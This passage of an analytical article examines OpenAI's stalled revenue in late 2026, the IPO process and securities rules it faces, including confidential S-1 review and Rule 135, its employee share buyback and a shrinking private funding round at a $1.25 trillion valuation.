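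One of Axios's sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Ehsan argued instead that the $7 billion employee share sale had freed people to leave by letting them cash in their shares. That may be true of someone who had been there for years, but Ehsan admitted it was odd for a revenue chief to leave after eight months while sales were doubling. The departures may have no common cause, since Simo was ill and OpenAI may have pushed Dresser out.

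### Flat sales in October and November

On December 3 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. One source said this was about 20% below the company's internal forecast, which would put the forecast at about $62 billion.

OpenAI had forecast a run rate of $70 billion for the end of December. If the run rate grew to that level by a steady percentage each month from $50 billion at the end of September, it would be $62.6 billion at the end of November, almost exactly the implied forecast. The internal forecast was therefore probably the same one that investors had seen during the funding talks. To meet it after two flat months, OpenAI would have to raise its run rate by 40% in December, twice July's growth.

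If sales stay level, they will total about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and about $35 billion for all of 2026. The yearly total would be about $2 billion less than an estimate based on run rates alone.

The Journal's sources blamed the levelling off on GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, though its reception was mixed. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) quoted an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was very impressed by GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

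A poor launch can explain only part of the stall, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, after the run rate had been flat for about six weeks. It is a better explanation for the missed forecast, since OpenAI had probably counted on a new model to lift sales as the July models had. Some customers may have put off spending in October while they waited for GPT-6.2, but none of the reports offers evidence of that.

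The sources also said that customers had not raised their spending as OpenAI had hoped. 박 specifies that this applied to both individuals and companies, so weak enterprise sales were not the only cause. This leaves open whether customers used the products less than OpenAI expected or paid less for each task. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that OpenAI projects part of its run rate from recent usage. If so, a pause in usage would affect the figure almost immediately.

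Competition is a plausible cause too, since Anthropic was ahead in coding and workplace tools and OpenAI had spent most of the year trying to catch up. But in the third quarter, just before the stall, OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50%, slightly faster than Anthropic's, which grew by 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion. Showing that Anthropic then took sales from OpenAI would require October and November figures from both companies. Forlini also mentions well-received models from Google and Amazon, but Google's Neon came out in late November and Amazon's Ergo in December, too late to have held back OpenAI's sales in October.

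OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly", that cybersecurity offered new commercial opportunities and that it was still early in realizing the technology's economic potential. It told Fortune that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, which is consistent with the Journal's report because the stall came afterwards. OpenAI did not dispute the $50 billion in any of the quoted statements. In April, by contrast, it had called the Journal's report of missed targets "prime clickbait" and said it was "firing on all cylinders", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*.

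Sales were about $12 billion a year short of the forecast, and advertising is too small to close that gap soon. Ads would have to grow from $3 billion to $15 billion to do it on their own. Cybersecurity is harder to judge because OpenAI gave no sales figure for it. The company is reportedly preparing new models for that market, and a few large contracts could help, but only if they add to existing sales rather than replace them.

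### The share falls of December 4

Asian markets reacted first, with sharp falls in Tokyo, Seoul and Taipei on Friday, December 4, according to Ploog. Citing the Guardian, Ploog wrote that the news about OpenAI's sales targets had added to wider unease about technology shares. Forlini reported that in the United States, CoreWeave fell 12% that day and Nvidia 8%.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had appeared before the Senate Banking Committee the day before, and Forlini attributes part of the turmoil in AI shares to that hearing. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, is therefore a better guide to investors' worries about OpenAI. Its December drop was larger than its falls of 7.4% after the April report of missed targets and 8% on the day of the October revenue report.

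Shares in Anthropic, which had listed in November, were roughly unchanged on the day and still 45% above their IPO price. If investors had feared that demand for AI in general was weakening, they would probably have sold Anthropic shares too. The steady price suggests they saw slow sales mainly as OpenAI's problem, and sold shares in the companies that depend on AI developers' spending on computing power.

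## The steps to a US listing and how far OpenAI has gone

OpenAI was still in the private part of the listing process on December 4, so investors had no OpenAI shares to sell. It had sent the SEC a confidential draft S-1 by June 8, 2026, but had not filed a public one by early December. The table gives the usual order of steps, though companies often work on several at once.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can stop it | OpenAI by early December 2026 |
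|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing banks | Proposals from investment banks | A team to sell the shares | Conflicts of interest, or no agreement on fees or value | Press reports name banks; OpenAI has not |
| Audited accounts | Three years of financial records | A signed audit report | Errors or missing records | Not public |
| Confidential submission | A draft S-1 | A private review by SEC staff | A draft with large gaps | Done, announced June 8 |
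| SEC comments | The staff's questions and the company's answers | A corrected draft | A dispute over accounting or disclosure | Not known |
| Public filing | A complete, signed S-1 and a fee | A prospectus that anyone can read | Accounts that are too old, or a change of plan | Not done |
| Roadshow | Presentations to fund managers | Orders for shares | Weak demand | Not done |
| Pricing | The orders | A final share price | A market fall, or a price the company won't accept | Not done |
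| First day of trading | Newly sold shares | A market price | A last-minute withdrawal | Not done |

### The banks

The banks that run an IPO are called underwriters. They investigate the company, help write the prospectus and find buyers. They usually buy the shares from the company at a small discount and immediately resell them to investors. Investors can sue the underwriters over a misleading prospectus, which gives the banks a reason to check it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, also reviews the underwriters' pay. King & Spalding's *Key Regulatory Considerations for IPOs* describes the rule that governs this review, Rule 5110, which also restricts when banks working on an IPO can sell certain shares they hold in the company.

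Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley are the only banks that all the reports name. The Wall Street Journal named them on May 20, according to Reuters' *OpenAI preparing to file for IPO in coming days or weeks* (2026). A source gave Reuters the same names that day, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026), and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) attributed them to a person familiar with the plan. OpenAI told Bloomberg only that it regularly looked at "a range of strategic options".

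Nine days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Said to Discuss Adding Citigroup, JPMorgan to IPO Lineup* (2026) reported that OpenAI had spoken to two more banks. investingLive, a financial news site, later listed JPMorgan as one of three banks leading the offering, but gave no source. OpenAI may have appointed JPMorgan by then, or the site may have mistaken talks for an appointment. On June 8, Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026), writing for Bloomberg, still named only Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley.

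OpenAI could submit its draft without a final list of underwriters. Since March 2025, the SEC has let companies leave underwriters' names out of their first draft, as BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements* explains.

### The accounts and how old they may be

A company of OpenAI's size has to include three years of audited income and cash-flow statements in its S-1, along with balance sheets for the last two year-ends. Finance chief Sarah Friar told the Associated Press in April that OpenAI was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for example by measuring revenue the way a listed company has to (*‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). She was describing OpenAI's methods, and the company has not published its audited results.

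The SEC's accounting rules, Regulation S-X, also limit how old the accounts in an S-1 can be when the SEC clears the shares for sale, normally the day before trading starts. A first-time issuer whose financial year ends in December can use third-quarter accounts until about 45 days after the year-end. After that, the S-1 needs audited accounts for the full year, and from mid-May it needs first-quarter figures as well.

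By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Under the existing rules, the financial statements it would need depend on the month it lists.

| Start of trading in 2027 | Audited years | Newer unaudited figures |
|---|---|---|
| January to mid-February | 2023, 2024 and 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
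| Mid-February to mid-May | 2024, 2025 and 2026 | None |
| Mid-May to the end of June | 2024, 2025 and 2026 | First quarter of 2027 |

OpenAI could list without audited 2026 accounts only in the first six or seven weeks of 2027. It would have to file publicly by about late January, and on December 1 it was still trying to complete a private funding round. A spring listing, after the 2026 audit, seems more likely.

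Investors could then compare the run rates reported in the press with audited revenue for 2026. If any of OpenAI's drafts included revenue for the first nine months, investors might also be able to subtract it from the full-year total to find revenue for the fourth quarter, when sales reportedly stopped growing. A company has to publish its drafts along with the final document.

These dates could still change. An SEC proposal from May 2026 included limited changes to the rules on how old a company's financial statements can be (Ropes & Gray, 2026). According to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes reforms to registered offerings and public company reporting framework*, the agency could adopt final rules before the end of 2026, in time to affect offerings in 2027.

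### Why a company this large can submit in private

The JOBS Act, a 2012 law meant to encourage IPOs, introduced confidential review for "emerging growth companies", which today means those with less than $1.235 billion in yearly revenue. OpenAI is too large to qualify, since it now brings in more than that in two weeks. But in 2017, as Fried Frank (2025) recounts, the SEC's staff extended confidential review to all companies planning an IPO, and they broadened it again in March 2025.

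Larger companies get weaker confidentiality than emerging growth companies, whose drafts are protected by law. The SEC staff's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024) advises other companies to request confidential treatment under Rule 83, because without it a journalist or competitor might obtain the draft through a freedom of information request. It adds that a public statement about the offering may affect whether the SEC can refuse such a request, so OpenAI took on a small risk by announcing its submission.

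The main benefit of filing confidentially is that a company can learn the SEC's objections before competitors and investors see its accounts. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the SEC does not post drafts on EDGAR, its public database, so its comments and the company's replies stay private until shortly before the sale. A company that abandons its IPO may avoid disclosure altogether (Cooley, 2025), so OpenAI could keep its accounts private if it dropped its plan before filing publicly.

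The SEC staff treat submitting a draft registration statement as legally distinct from filing one, although many headlines said that OpenAI had "filed" for an IPO. A draft requires no fee and no signatures from the company's officers. More importantly for OpenAI, submitting a draft does not lift the ban on offering shares to the public before filing.

### The announcement of June 8

OpenAI said it had "recently submitted a confidential S-1" and was announcing this only because it expected the news to leak. It left the timing of a listing open and called the choice "a complicated set of tradeoffs", since some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company".

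OpenAI did not say what would be easier to do as a private company. A private company can miss a forecast or change a major contract without publishing quarterly results or facing a same-day fall in its share price, so OpenAI could have meant many things. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Starts IPO Process With Confidential SEC Filing* (2026) took the notice to mean that OpenAI had not decided "when, or whether" to list. OpenAI wrote only about timing, but a confidential submission does not oblige it to list.

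The notice did not include the number of shares, the amount OpenAI hoped to raise, the banks or the date of the submission. *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic*, a brief Reuters story (Saini and Biswas, 2026), reported that OpenAI had filed on Monday, June 8, the day of the announcement. OpenAI probably submitted its draft before that day, because it used the word "recently" in the notice.

InvestingLive reported that OpenAI submitted the draft on May 22. That date probably came from a forecast, since the Wall Street Journal had reported on May 20 that OpenAI might submit the draft "as early as Friday", which was May 22. On May 29, Bloomberg still expected the submission "within weeks". If Bloomberg's information was current, OpenAI submitted the draft between May 29 and June 8. But its sources may not have known that the SEC already had the draft, so May 22 remains possible.

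### Rule 135 and what OpenAI may say

OpenAI's announcement states in its second paragraph that it was made under Rule 135 of the Securities Act of 1933 and that OpenAI was not offering to sell securities or asking anyone to buy them.

The Securities Act bans public offers of shares before a company files a registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, to include publicity that could stir up demand for the shares even if it never mentions a sale. Lawyers call a violation "gun-jumping". Rule 135 exempts a bare notice that a company plans an offering. The notice may give the company's name, the type and amount of securities, the expected timing, and a brief description of the offering's manner and purpose. It must include the disclaimer that OpenAI used, and it may not name the underwriters, so the lack of bank names in OpenAI's notice doesn't mean that it had no underwriters.

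The notice includes more commentary than most. The list of permitted content covers timing, but not its remark about expected leaks. That remark seems harmless because it gives nobody a reason to buy shares. Around the same time, Altman published a much more promotional statement, which he kept separate from the notice. It set out plans for an automated AI researcher and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people at many tasks.

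While preparing an IPO, a company can still advertise its products and release the kind of factual information it regularly gives to customers. This permission does not cover forecasts or information aimed at investors. OpenAI's public post about its new revenue chief in August fits this pattern, as it left out the sales growth mentioned in Brockman's staff note.

Before its IPO, OpenAI can privately ask large funds whether they would want its shares, provided it tells them nothing that conflicts with the S-1. The SEC has allowed all companies to "test the waters" with professional investors in this way since 2019, under Rule 163B. The JOBS Act contains a similar permission for smaller companies, but SEC staff said in 2024 that a company of OpenAI's size can't use it.

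In a September podcast interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO and said that concerns about AI safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). A month earlier, executives had told shareholders that the confidential filing prevented them from discussing timing. Altman's answer suggests that this was caution more than a strict ban. His answer also carried little legal risk, since saying that now is a bad time to list does little to raise demand for the shares.

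If a company says too much, the SEC can delay the IPO until the effect has worn off, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google had to add the full text to its prospectus.

The SEC may soon loosen the rules. In a speech on May 26, its chairman, Paul Atkins, called them a "spider web" and asked for considerable changes to suit modern communications, according to Debevoise's *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process* (2026). Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reported that the rules had gone more than 20 years without an update.

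### SEC comments and the public filing

SEC staff usually send their first comments about a month after they receive a draft. They might ask a company to explain how it counts partner sales or to back up a claim about its market. The company answers each point and submits a revised draft, and the two sides repeat this until the staff have no more questions. The staff check only whether the disclosure is complete and follows the rules.

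OpenAI has not said how many rounds of SEC questions it has been through. Anthropic announced its confidential submission on June 1 and filed publicly on October 26, nearly five months later. OpenAI had been in the confidential stage for about six months by early December. SEC questions may have taken up some of that time, but the reported reasons for the delay were OpenAI's own.

Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* described the submissions by Anthropic and OpenAI as a way to be ready "to pull the trigger at any time". Staying ready takes some work, because the accounts in the draft get older each quarter and the SEC can raise new questions about new accounts. OpenAI would also have to revise the text for events such as the departure of senior executives or a change to its agreement with Microsoft.

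The company must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before the roadshow begins. Companies agree to this in a cover letter when they submit their first draft, according to the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*. The 15-day wait still applied in May 2026, when Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026) listed shortening or abolishing it among suggested changes to the process.

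The first public version has to be complete, with signatures, signed audit reports and the filing fee. OpenAI would also have to publish its original draft and every revision. Readers could then compare what it told the SEC in the summer of 2026 with what it told investors in 2027, including any risks it added or played down. The SEC would publish its comment letters and OpenAI's replies no earlier than 20 business days after clearing the S-1, so people who bought on the first day could not read them beforehand.

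A public S-1 would include the revenue breakdown and formal risk factors that TechRepublic noted were missing in June. Companies usually leave the share price blank at first and add an expected range shortly before the roadshow.

### Roadshow, pricing and trading

During the roadshow, executives spend a week or two presenting the company to fund managers, in person and by video. The banks record how many shares each fund wants and at what price. When the orders are in, the company asks the SEC to clear the S-1, agrees on a final price with the banks and divides the shares among the buyers. Trading normally begins the next morning with an auction that sets the opening price. Agreements called lock-ups usually bar employees and earlier investors from selling for several months.

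Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX went through these steps just as OpenAI was starting. Reuters expected its public filing on May 20, which would have allowed a roadshow from June 4. The Associated Press reported on June 9 that the roadshow had begun. According to RTTNews, SpaceX planned to sell about 556 million shares at $135 each, which comes to roughly $75 billion. It was due to start trading on the Nasdaq on June 12, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026).

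That timetable leaves 23 days between the public filing and the first trades. If OpenAI moved equally fast, the public would have that long to study its accounts before it listed. Anyone watching for an OpenAI listing can therefore largely ignore reports of target dates until a public S-1 appears.

### The foundation and Microsoft

OpenAI's prospectus would have to explain its unusual control structure. In October 2025 the company reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and can appoint and remove its directors, so IPO investors would have little say over who ran the company unless OpenAI changed this first.

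The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to the reorganization. When deciding safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and the foundation's safety committee can block a model's release. OpenAI would need to tell investors plainly in a prospectus that it might hold back a profitable product for such reasons.

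When OpenAI reorganized, it put the foundation's stake at about 26% and Microsoft's at about 27%. InvestingLive still gave roughly 27% for Microsoft in June 2026, but that figure was probably out of date. The site also reported that OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation included the new money, as TechRepublic indicates, and all of the money bought new shares, investors in the round received about 14% of the company. That would have reduced Microsoft's stake to about 23% and the foundation's to about 22%, unless they bought shares in the round. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, put its own stake at about 11% at the end of 2025, before that round.

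An S-1 would replace these estimates with a table of everyone who holds more than 5%. OpenAI would also have to describe its significant dealings with those holders and attach its most important contracts, though it could black out some commercial terms. Microsoft is both a shareholder and a major supplier of computing power to OpenAI, so the filing could also help show how much Azure income was in the $40 billion run rate reported in August.

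### Lawsuits

A company must describe any significant lawsuit in its S-1, including the court, the main parties, the facts alleged and what the other side wants. It can leave out routine disputes. If a loss is probable and the company can estimate it, the company must record the loss in its accounts even before a verdict.

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, sued to undo its conversion to a for-profit business and remove Altman from the leadership. In May 2026 a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Two days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to submit its draft S-1 within weeks. The timing suggests that OpenAI had been waiting for the verdict, though none of the sources said so.

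The dismissal removed the immediate threat to OpenAI, but it rested on Musk's delay in suing and did not establish that OpenAI had acted properly. Musk planned to appeal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI could file confidential IPO paperwork within days*. If an appeals court overturned the finding on delay, a new trial could reopen the question of whether OpenAI had been entitled to convert. New shareholders would then own part of a company whose legal form was in dispute. Even if the appeal were unlikely to succeed, OpenAI would have to disclose it if it was still pending at the time of the listing.

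Other lawsuits concern how OpenAI builds its products and how they affect users. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying its articles to train AI models. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to the death. For investors, the precedent may matter more than the damages in any one case. A copyright defeat could raise the cost of training every future model, and a ruling that OpenAI is liable for harmful conversations could affect a product with more than a billion weekly users.

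## The share buyback and the private funding round

In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to unnamed people familiar with the deal. From September, it tried to raise up to $30 billion from private investors. Its S-1 stayed private during this time.

A company about to list can have good reasons for both a share buyback and a private funding round. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares and options, and employees may owe tax on them long before they can sell. Even after a listing, lock-ups would prevent most employees from selling for months. A tender offer, which is an offer to buy existing holders' shares at a set price, lets employees sell some of their shares earlier.

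A private funding round covers the company's own expenses while it waits for a good time to list, and gives its bankers a recent share price to start from. If that price proves too high and the company lists for less, its newest investors have a loss on paper. Some investors insist in advance on receiving extra shares if this happens. The payments company Square had to issue such shares when it listed in 2015. OpenAI has not published its investors' terms.

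Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and its founder holds 20 of them. The table shows the effect of three kinds of deal.

| Deal | Company's cash | Shares | Company's value | Price per share | Founder's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees sell 10 shares to an outside investor | No change | 100 | $1,000 | $10 | 20% |
| The company buys 10 shares from employees and cancels them | Down $100 | 90 | $900 | $10 | 22.2% |
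| The company sells 10 new shares to an investor | Up $100 | 110 | $1,100 | $10 | 18.2% |

The share price stays at $10 in every row because $10 was a fair price. If the shares were worth $15, the buyback would benefit everyone who kept theirs. The company would pay $100 for shares worth $150, leaving $1,400 of value for 90 shares, or about $15.56 each.

### Buying shares from employees

In OpenAI's earlier employee share sales, investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought the shares. Employees sold $1.5 billion of shares in a 2024 sale and $6.6 billion in an October 2025 sale that valued the company at $500 billion. The investors' money went to the employees, so OpenAI's cash did not change.

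金融界 reported that OpenAI itself was the buyer in August 2026, so the $7 billion came from the company's own funds. The Information had reported that OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in cash in the first quarter. The buyback therefore used nearly as much cash as OpenAI would burn in six months at that rate.

Employees sold about 0.8% of OpenAI ($7 billion at an $852 billion valuation), down from 1.3% in the previous sale ($6.6 billion at $500 billion). If OpenAI cancelled the shares, a holder with 23%, the rough estimate for Microsoft, would have gained about 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI may instead have kept the shares to pay future staff, in which case the gain would shrink as it handed them out.

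The $852 billion valuation was the one investors had accepted in March. OpenAI had been preparing the offer since that round closed, which may explain why it kept the old price even after its run rate had grown by a fifth in a month. In April, outsiders were paying about 3% more on Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, where The Paypers reported a valuation of around $880 billion.

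By November investors were buying at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would have made the employees' $7 billion of shares worth about $10 billion. Employees who kept their shares gained the difference on paper, but unlike those who had sold for cash, they might not be able to sell until well into 2027, at an uncertain price.

Anthropic's employee share sale earlier in the year fell short of the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy. The Information suggested that some employees held on to their shares because they expected a better price after an IPO. At OpenAI, many employees had fully owned their shares for some time, according to Javier Avalos, chief executive of the private-market data company Caplight, and that puts pressure on a company to let them sell. Both companies had also been cracking down on unauthorized sales, including those through funds that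 exist only to hold one company's shares, so employees could cash out mainly through their own company's offer.

### How much of the $122 billion had arrived

On February 27, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. By March 31, other investors had brought the total to $122 billion, which put the valuation at $852 billion including the new money.

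OpenAI (2026) described the $122 billion as "committed capital", which was more careful than the wording of many headlines. Investors had promised to pay it, but much of the money was due later or only under certain conditions. Bloomberg wrote in *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) that Nvidia and SoftBank had each "put in" $30 billion, suggesting that they had already paid the full amount.

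The table follows the payment schedule in Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) and the investors' notices. It assumes the smaller investors paid in full at the start.

| Investor | Promised | Around the end of March | July 1 | October 1 | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion | | | $35 billion |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | |
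| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | |
| All others | $12 billion | $12 billion | | | |
| Total | $122 billion | $47 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $35 billion |

On this schedule, OpenAI had received about $47 billion when it announced the $122 billion round, and about $67 billion by the August buyback. Amazon confirmed its first payment in a quarterly report quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). SoftBank confirmed its first two payments in *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and borrowed the full $10 billion for each.

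An investor may pay in installments without having doubts. SoftBank made an earlier commitment to OpenAI in March 2025 and paid the last $22.5 billion that December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). It also has a reason to keep paying when OpenAI's valuation rises, because all three of its 2026 payments buy shares at the $730 billion pre-money valuation, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The last payment fell due on October 1, days after OpenAI had begun asking other investors for a price based on a $1.4 trillion valuation.

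Amazon's remaining $35 billion is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that it depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. OpenAI had not gone public by early December. The offer expires at the end of 2028, or sooner in some circumstances, according to a copy of Amazon's SEC filing on Boardroom Alpha.

If Amazon meets its commitment after a listing, it will buy ordinary listed shares at the March price. That could be expensive for the other shareholders. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would be giving Amazon shares worth about $51 billion for $35 billion in cash.

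The $852 billion post-money valuation also includes this conditional money as though OpenAI already had it. Without Amazon's $35 billion, the valuation would be $817 billion, and the March investors would own about 10.6% of the company, compared with 14.3% if they all pay in full. The foundation's and Microsoft's stakes may therefore have shrunk less than they would if OpenAI received the full $122 billion.

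Much of the money comes from OpenAI's suppliers. Amazon and Nvidia promised a combined $80 billion, almost two-thirds of the round, and OpenAI agreed at the same time to use large amounts of their computing equipment. Part of their investment will presumably return to them as payment for chips and cloud services.

### From $30 billion to $11 billion

OpenAI returned to investors in September. It wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to a December 1 Financial Times story that drew on six people familiar with the fundraising. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the story in detail. Two weeks into the fundraising, the dispute over OpenAI's September run rate became public.

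On October 22 CNBC reported that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 11% below the valuation it first sought. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm, though Bloomberg described Coatue as still in talks to co-lead. *OpenAI cuts its valuation target to $1.25tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also spoken to BlackRock and several Emirati funds, including MGX, which the government of Abu Dhabi backs. OpenAI asked investors to sign by the end of the following week.

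On the day of that deadline, Friday, October 30, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its target to about $20 billion. The Wall Street Journal's sources put the amount raised at less than half of the original $30 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts its funding round target to $20bn, FT reports* that the American venture capital firms Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to invest. Wealthy individuals would be able to buy in later at the same valuation.

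Investors wired about $11 billion to OpenAI on November 6, according to Bloomberg's sources, and up to $9 billion more could follow (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Unlike much of the March total, this $11 billion was money received. Friar confirmed around then that the round was still open (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March*).

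A later report, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), gave a higher total of $15 billion on November 12, citing a post on X that attributed the figure to CNBC. The extra $4 billion could be money that investors had promised but not yet paid. But the Financial Times still put the amount secured at about $11 billion on December 1, and its figure is safer to use because it is better sourced.

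If it is right, the round had not grown for a month. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net, had already reported $11 billion on November 2. OpenAI responded to the shortfall by giving investors more time.

OpenAI bought back about 0.8% of its shares in August and sold slightly under 0.9% in November in return for the first payment of the autumn round. The two deals left the number of shares almost unchanged, but OpenAI ended up with about $4 billion more cash because it sold at a much higher price than it had paid.

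### Before or after the new money

Reports differ on whether the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money. CNBC described it as excluding that money, which makes it a pre-money valuation. The HedgeCo.Net article says that the Financial Times called it post-money. The table shows the difference if OpenAI raises the full $20 billion.

| | If $1.25 trillion is pre-money | If $1.25 trillion is post-money |
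|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $1.25 trillion | $1.23 trillion |
| Value after the round | $1.27 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| New investors' stake | 1.57% | 1.60% |
| Rise in share price since March | About 47% | About 44% |

Friar said publicly that the new valuation was almost one and a half times the March valuation. That fits both columns, so her comment doesn't settle the matter.

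The valuation seems somewhat more likely to be pre-money. OpenAI did not know how much it would raise and planned to let investors in at different times on the same terms. A fixed pre-money valuation keeps the share price the same however much the company raises, whereas a fixed post-money valuation would require a new price each time the size of the round changed. OpenAI also began its March round with a pre-money figure, and the post-money figure grew from $840 billion to $852 billion as more investors joined.

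The disagreement changes the share price by only about 1.6%, so it matters little to buyers, but it would matter more to someone comparing valuations across rounds. March's $730 billion valuation leaves out $122 billion of new money that later holders share in, so the 71% rise from that figure to $1.25 trillion overstates the increase.

### Why investors held back

Some investors had objected to the $1.4 trillion price before OpenAI lowered it on October 22. The Nasdaq then fell further, losing 2.9% on October 30 to end 7.8% below its October 6 record close. The Financial Times reported that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. The market's decline probably explains the smaller target better than it explains the lower price, because the worst falls came in the week after the price cut.

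Anthropic's listing in November further reduced demand. OpenAI had hoped to close its round first because the two companies draw on similar investors, but it closed only the first $11 billion in time. Anthropic raised $81 billion according to Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, or more than $100 billion according to Faisal's article, and either sum is several times what OpenAI was seeking. The shares were also priced to value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, below early expectations of $2 trillion, which made it harder for OpenAI to defend a valuation only a sixth lower than Anthropic's. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI."

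OpenAI's larger losses gave investors a reason to value it differently from Anthropic. It had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, counting the cost of paying staff in shares, while Anthropic lost about $567 million. Investors also complained that OpenAI's finances were opaque. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) lists ambiguous annualized figures and non-binding spending commitments among their objections. After the October dispute, an investor could reasonably ask for a better measure of sales than a run rate.

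OpenAI's handling of the round also annoyed some of its backers, who, Kitson reports, disliked hearing the lower valuation presented as a benefit. New investors would get more shares for their money, but existing shareholders had just seen the company's asking price fall by $150 billion.

One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. This is only one adviser's experience, but it contrasts sharply with March, when individuals invested more than $3 billion through their banks. Two investors thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood around AI improved. Anyone who believed them had little reason to buy in December, because the shares might be cheaper in the spring.

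OpenAI could not easily solve this by lowering the price again. Investors had already paid $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and offering later investors a lower price would have disadvantaged them. OpenAI answered its critics by pointing to its third-quarter growth and nearly 100 million paying customers.

### An "opportunistic" bridge

People familiar with the deal described it to CNBC as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible IPO. A bridge round funds a company until a larger fundraising. "Opportunistic" implies that OpenAI was taking money because it was available, without urgently needing it, which is also the impression a seller of the shares would want to give.

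The cash figures partly support the description. Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal's article, carried a headline citing The Information that put OpenAI on track to burn $45 billion in 2026. If the March investors kept to their schedule, they had paid about $87 billion by October 1, enough to cover that burn and the $7 billion buyback with more than $30 billion left over. OpenAI also had a credit line of about $4.7 billion, which it had not used by the end of March. It would have been unlikely to spend $7 billion on its employees' shares if it were close to running out of money.

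OpenAI had less choice about raising the money over a longer period. At $45 billion a year, $11 billion lasts about three months and $20 billion a little over five. OpenAI told investors in February that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and Kitson notes that its lack of a credit rating makes cheap loans hard to get. By December, "opportunistic" no longer described the round well, because OpenAI had lowered its price, cut its target and missed its own deadline.

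The Emirati investors may have wanted OpenAI's business as well as its shares. The deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region, so some of their money could come back as rent, much as Amazon and Nvidia could recover some of theirs. For OpenAI, the investment would be useful even at a disappointing price, because it needs the capacity as well as the cash.

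## When OpenAI said it would list

OpenAI had not announced a listing date by early December 2026. Its executives had ruled out 2026 and spoken of 2027, but the more specific "first half of 2027" comes from a newspaper report. The table lists the main statements and reports in order.

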